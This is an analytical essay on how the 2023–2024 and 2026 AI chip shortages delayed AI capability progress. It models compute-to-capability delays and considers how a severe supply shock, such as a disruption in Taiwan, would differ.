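Here *A* is the efficiency of current methods and *E* is the compute available for experiments. *λ* measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and *β* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Efficiency eventually grows at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training compute and experimental compute grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute.

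The model leaves out researchers, so it effectively assumes that adding more of them, human or AI, can't speed up progress without more chips. The paper also reports a version in which researchers matter and their number keeps growing 1.6× a year. In that version, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The main version was applied to OpenAI's own projections, in which its compute spending grows at close to the past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Under those projections, a model that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For a model that succeeds 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

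These delays are so long because the slowdown is permanent. Each year of slower growth leaves the developer further behind, so the hardest milestones are delayed the most. The 2023 shortage instead delayed the supply of chips by a few months, and supply kept growing at a similar pace. In the same model, delaying all compute by three months eventually puts the time horizon three months behind, but no more. In the version that includes staff, compute accounts for about 90% of growth, which makes the delay 2.7 months. Tadepalli cites faster growth in OpenAI's staff, about 2.3× a year. With that figure and compute growing 4.5× a year, compute's share would be closer to 80% and the delay would be 2.4 months.

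The evidence for the model is limited because compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so the historical data can't show what happens to one when the other slows. Whitfill and colleagues found that time horizons rise with training compute at a similar rate in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, though the gains leveled off slightly in the largest models. When the researchers allowed for this, the estimated delays grew, and the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon rose from two years to seven.

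According to the Epoch AI essay, however, capabilities improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. This suggests that progress is less closely tied to the size of training runs than the simplest version of the model implies. It doesn't refute the model, which counts all research compute and not only final training runs.

### The range for a shortage of the measured size

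The table converts a delay in compute into a delay in capability, in months, under different assumptions about where better methods come from.

| Assumption | Chips 1.5 months late | Chips 3 months late | Chips 12 months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows 10× a year regardless of chips | 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Efficiency grows 6× a year regardless of chips | 0.7 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| Efficiency grows 3× a year regardless of chips | 0.9 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
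| Many methods pay off only at scale | 1.1 | 2.2 | 9.0 |
| Finding methods takes both chips and staff | 1.4 | 2.7 | 10.8 |
| Finding methods depends entirely on chips | 1.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |

The lower rows are more realistic in the long run because experiments use so much of the compute. But the left-hand column is more relevant to frontier developers, who were mostly among the first to receive chips. A frontier developer whose chips arrived a month and a half late would have ended up about a month behind.

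The twelve-month column applies to the companies that waited longest for chips, and it probably overstates the delay to their capabilities, because they could copy others' methods. MIRI estimates that efficiency improves 16–60× a year for a company that is catching up. At that rate, a twelve-month wait for chips would delay its capabilities by only three or four months.

The loss could be larger for a developer that put its customers first, as Altman said he would. With OpenAI's 2024 budget, a 20% cut in total compute that fell entirely on research and development would reduce research and development compute by 27%. If supply grows 2.5× a year, research would be 4.2 months behind instead of 2.9. Even if the whole delay carried over into capability, it would be shorter than the minimum delay detectable in benchmark scores, which is about five months.

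## What a brief, partial shortage can show about a severe one

A leading developer can live with a delay of a month or two, but an invasion, blockade or earthquake in Taiwan could cut off most of the world's supply of new leading-edge AI chips for a year or more. Nearly all such chips pass through TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The H100 shortage gives some idea of who would run short first in such a shock and how companies would ration, but it is a poor guide to how long AI progress would be delayed.

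### Slower growth compared with lost supply

| | 2023–2024 shortage | Severe shock |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demand met | About 80% in the fall of 2023 | Perhaps 20% |
| Length | About a year for the H100 | A year or more, possibly with no known end |
| Cause | Orders jumped | Factories stop or cannot ship |
| Warning | Almost none | Months, or none |
| Output of new AI chips | Growing several-fold a year | Falls by more than half |

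The last row matters most. In 2023 buyers received fewer chips than they wanted but many more than the year before. In a severe shock, after a short delay, they would receive far fewer than the year before. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic die about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, so if only the wafer plants stopped, chips already in production could keep arriving for almost four months. But TSMC also does most of its packaging in Taiwan, so many of those chips might never ship.

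A shortage's effect on AI progress also depends on its cause. The 2023 AI boom brought money and talent along with the shortage, whereas a war or natural disaster could shrink the budgets that pay for AI research.

Companies that get a warning can stockpile. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new American export controls blocked those sales. Stockpiling ahead of a crisis in Taiwan would be harder, because every developer would want the same chips at once and TSMC has little spare capacity to make more.

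### How long the buffers would last

Developers got through the H100 shortage partly by drawing on reserves, and most of these work only once.

When H100s were scarce, developers still had A100s, the chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release. Old chips would probably stay in use even longer in a severe shock, because nothing better would replace them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that during another shortage in early 2026, some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years before. But old chips can only preserve existing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two thirds of the stock at the end of that year was less than a year old.

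Moving chips from customers to research helps only modestly. On OpenAI's 2024 budget, shutting down every product would have given its researchers 36% more compute but eliminated the company's revenue. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, so a 36% increase equals less than three months of normal growth.

A leading AI developer could gain more compute by outbidding weaker buyers than by taking chips from its own products. The leading developers do not use much of the world's AI compute, so there are many chips to bid for. If OpenAI doubled its compute this way, it would gain the equivalent of about six months of normal growth, or almost nine months if it also used the chips from its products. But each chip OpenAI gained from another buyer would be one that buyer lost, so only a few developers could do this. The share of compute left to bid for is also shrinking, because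 OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry.

A developer could also train for longer. Extending a 100-day run to nine months, which is about the longest worthwhile length, gives 2.7 times as much computation on the same chips. At the historical growth rate of 5× a year, that increase equals seven and a half months of growth, but the run also ends nearly six months later. Longer runs might make more sense in a severe shock, since there would be no better chips to wait for.

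Better methods are the only buffer against a chip shortage that can keep growing, but researchers need chips to run the experiments that produce them. The supply of chips for experiments grew more slowly in 2023 than researchers wanted, and in a severe shock it would hardly grow at all. Nobody has measured how fast a frontier developer improves its methods on a fixed stock of chips.

Developers could use up their reserves more easily in 2023 because TSMC was expanding and they expected the shortage to ease. A developer that doesn't know when its next chips will arrive has more reason to hoard. SemiAnalysis saw a mild form of this in early 2026, when customers who had rented chips on demand would not give them up even after prices rose.

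### Why the small delay cannot be scaled up

The H100 shortage left about a fifth of demand unmet and delayed the average buyer by one and a half to three months. If a severe shortage left four fifths unmet, scaling the delay in proportion would give six to twelve months.

The formula for converting a shortfall into a delay gives a longer one. With *f* = 0.2 (the share of demand met) and *g* = 2.5 (the yearly growth in supply since 2024),

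*t* = ln(1/0.2) / ln(2.5) = 1.61 / 0.92 ≈ 1.8 years

At the same growth rate, a shortfall of four fifths causes about seven times the delay of a shortfall of one fifth, because supply must grow fivefold to catch up instead of by a quarter.

Even 1.8 years is probably too short, because the formula works only if supply keeps growing, and a severe shock would stop that growth. If output stayed at the reduced level for a year and then grew 2.5× a year, it would take 2.8 years in total to reach the level buyers wanted at the start. Growth might also be slower if companies had to replace ruined plants. At 1.5× a year, catching up would take four years, not counting the year without growth. But if a blockade ended and left the plants undamaged, output could recover within months. The 2023 shortage doesn't show which of these is more likely, because output never fell.

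Developers use all their chips, not only the newest, so the total stock is a better measure of what they can do. Suppose the world's stock would normally triple each year, as it did in 2025. Starting from 1, it would reach 3 after one year and 9 after two.

| New chips lost | Stock after one year | Delay | Stock after two years | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth, while deliveries keep growing | 2.6 | 1.6 months | 7.4 | 2.1 months |
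| Four fifths, with no growth in the second year | 1.4 | 8 months | 1.8 | 18 months |
| All | 1.0 | 12 months | 1.0 | 24 months |

In the mild case, the delay hardly grows in the second year. In the severe case, it more than doubles, because the stock stays nearly flat while the trend keeps rising.

The buffers make the effect on AI progress even less proportional to the size of the shortage. In a severe shortage, a well-placed developer could draw on them for most of the first year with little sign of trouble, then slow down sharply once they ran out. The H100 shortage eased before any leading developer is known to have used up its buffers, so it cannot show when that would happen.

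### The shortage of 2026

A second shortage began in late 2025, before supply had fully caught up after the first. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes supplies of advanced wafers, packaging and HBM as tight since 2023, though which was tightest changed over time.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded its CoWoS capacity to 65,000–75,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four companies' share fell to 80–85%, although its separate estimate for 2025 as a whole is above 90%.

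HBM became the tighter limit during 2025. Newer chips need much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. By the second half of the year, the same four companies were using nearly the entire world supply. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two thirds of the increase. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the memory bottleneck was likely to last through 2027.

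Rental prices rose a little later. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 companies in the rental market each month, found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. On-demand rentals sold out for every type of chip, and customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. SemiAnalysis also helps AI developers find chips to rent, so it has some interest in a busy market, but its prices are better evidence than advertised rates because it checks survey answers against actual transactions.

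Ordinary memory added to the problem. By early 2026, contract prices for one common type of server memory were on track to reach about five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result.

AI companies again cut back on what they offered. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was making "very tough trades" about projects it could not pursue for lack of compute (The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Tunguz, 2026, *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*). Tunguz also reports that the cloud company CoreWeave raised prices by 20% and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three.

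In October TSMC still expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, even after checking whether its customers would have enough power and money to use the chips, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. But by the end of November, rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which relayed The Information's reporting. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". New export controls had left extra chips in the United States, while costly financing and slow data center construction had reduced demand.

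The market had split in much the same way in early 2024. Elon Musk confirmed SpaceX had cut its rents for small clusters but said prices for large training clusters were still rising. Brokers told The Information that some AI startups were quietly trying to offload rented servers they did not need. Buyers had again queued for more chips than they would use.

Frontier models improved quickly throughout, even though memory had become a major bottleneck and companies were using far more compute to run AI agents. In September 2026, the trend for reasoning models was still about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This makes it less likely that progress continued through the 2023–2024 shortage by luck.

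The second case has the same weakness as the first, because supply was growing both times. New computing capacity has grown 2.5× a year, and Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped has grown 4.0–4.5× a year, even though memory was the scarce component. The total computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The record for the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

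Neither shortage shows what happens when chip deliveries fall. The second also does not rule out that scarcity slowed progress, because no one knows how fast models would have improved in 2026 if developers had had all the chips they wanted.

### What carries over to a severe shock

Both shortages are good evidence that the supply of packaging and HBM is harder to expand quickly than the supply of advanced wafers, which AI chip designers could get by outbidding phone makers.

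A disruption in Taiwan would change which inputs are scarcest. Wafers and packaging would both run short, and AI chip companies could not get more wafers by outbidding phone makers if production for phones had stopped too. HBM might pile up instead, because the leading supplier is in South Korea and the memory is of little use until TSMC packages it with a processor.

The time TSMC needs to expand also suggests a minimum for how long it would take to replace lost plants. TSMC took about a year to nearly double its packaging capacity in 2025, with working factories, trained staff and customers eager to pay. New wafer plants take longer. In October 2026 TSMC announced an additional plant in Tainan that is due to start volume production in the first half of 2028, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*. The company plans 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and only five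 or six abroad, so most of the new capacity would be exposed to the same disruption. Replacing lost plants elsewhere would probably take longer than either kind of expansion, especially because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

In a severe shortage, the biggest customers would probably still get chips first. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest cloud companies held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. In 2026, AI developers signed four- and five-year contracts for clusters of 24,000 chips or more. But when SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left.

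Suppliers would probably also ration in similar ways during a severe shortage. They favored familiar customers in 2023 and demanded longer contracts and larger advance payments in 2026. AI companies limited or dropped products. In a severe shortage, governments might take over some of these decisions, since they already control who can buy AI chips abroad.

A brief, partial shortage cannot show how long a severe one would delay AI progress, or whether it would stop it. In models of AI progress, a twelve-month delay in compute delays capabilities by roughly five to twelve months, but these models are based on years when both compute and capabilities were rising. In a severe shortage, progress might continue for a year or two on methods that developers had not yet fully used, or it might slow within months if experiments turned out to be essential.

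Rivals' responses are just as hard to predict. In both shortages, developers competed for a growing supply and could expect to get chips eventually. A disruption in Taiwan would affect them unequally. About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so American developers would start with far more chips but lose nearly all their new supply. China would keep a small supply of new chips because Huawei, which accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025, uses a separate manufacturing chain. But Chinese developers also rely on smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates made up about a third of the country's compute at the end of 2025, and that supply would also shrink.
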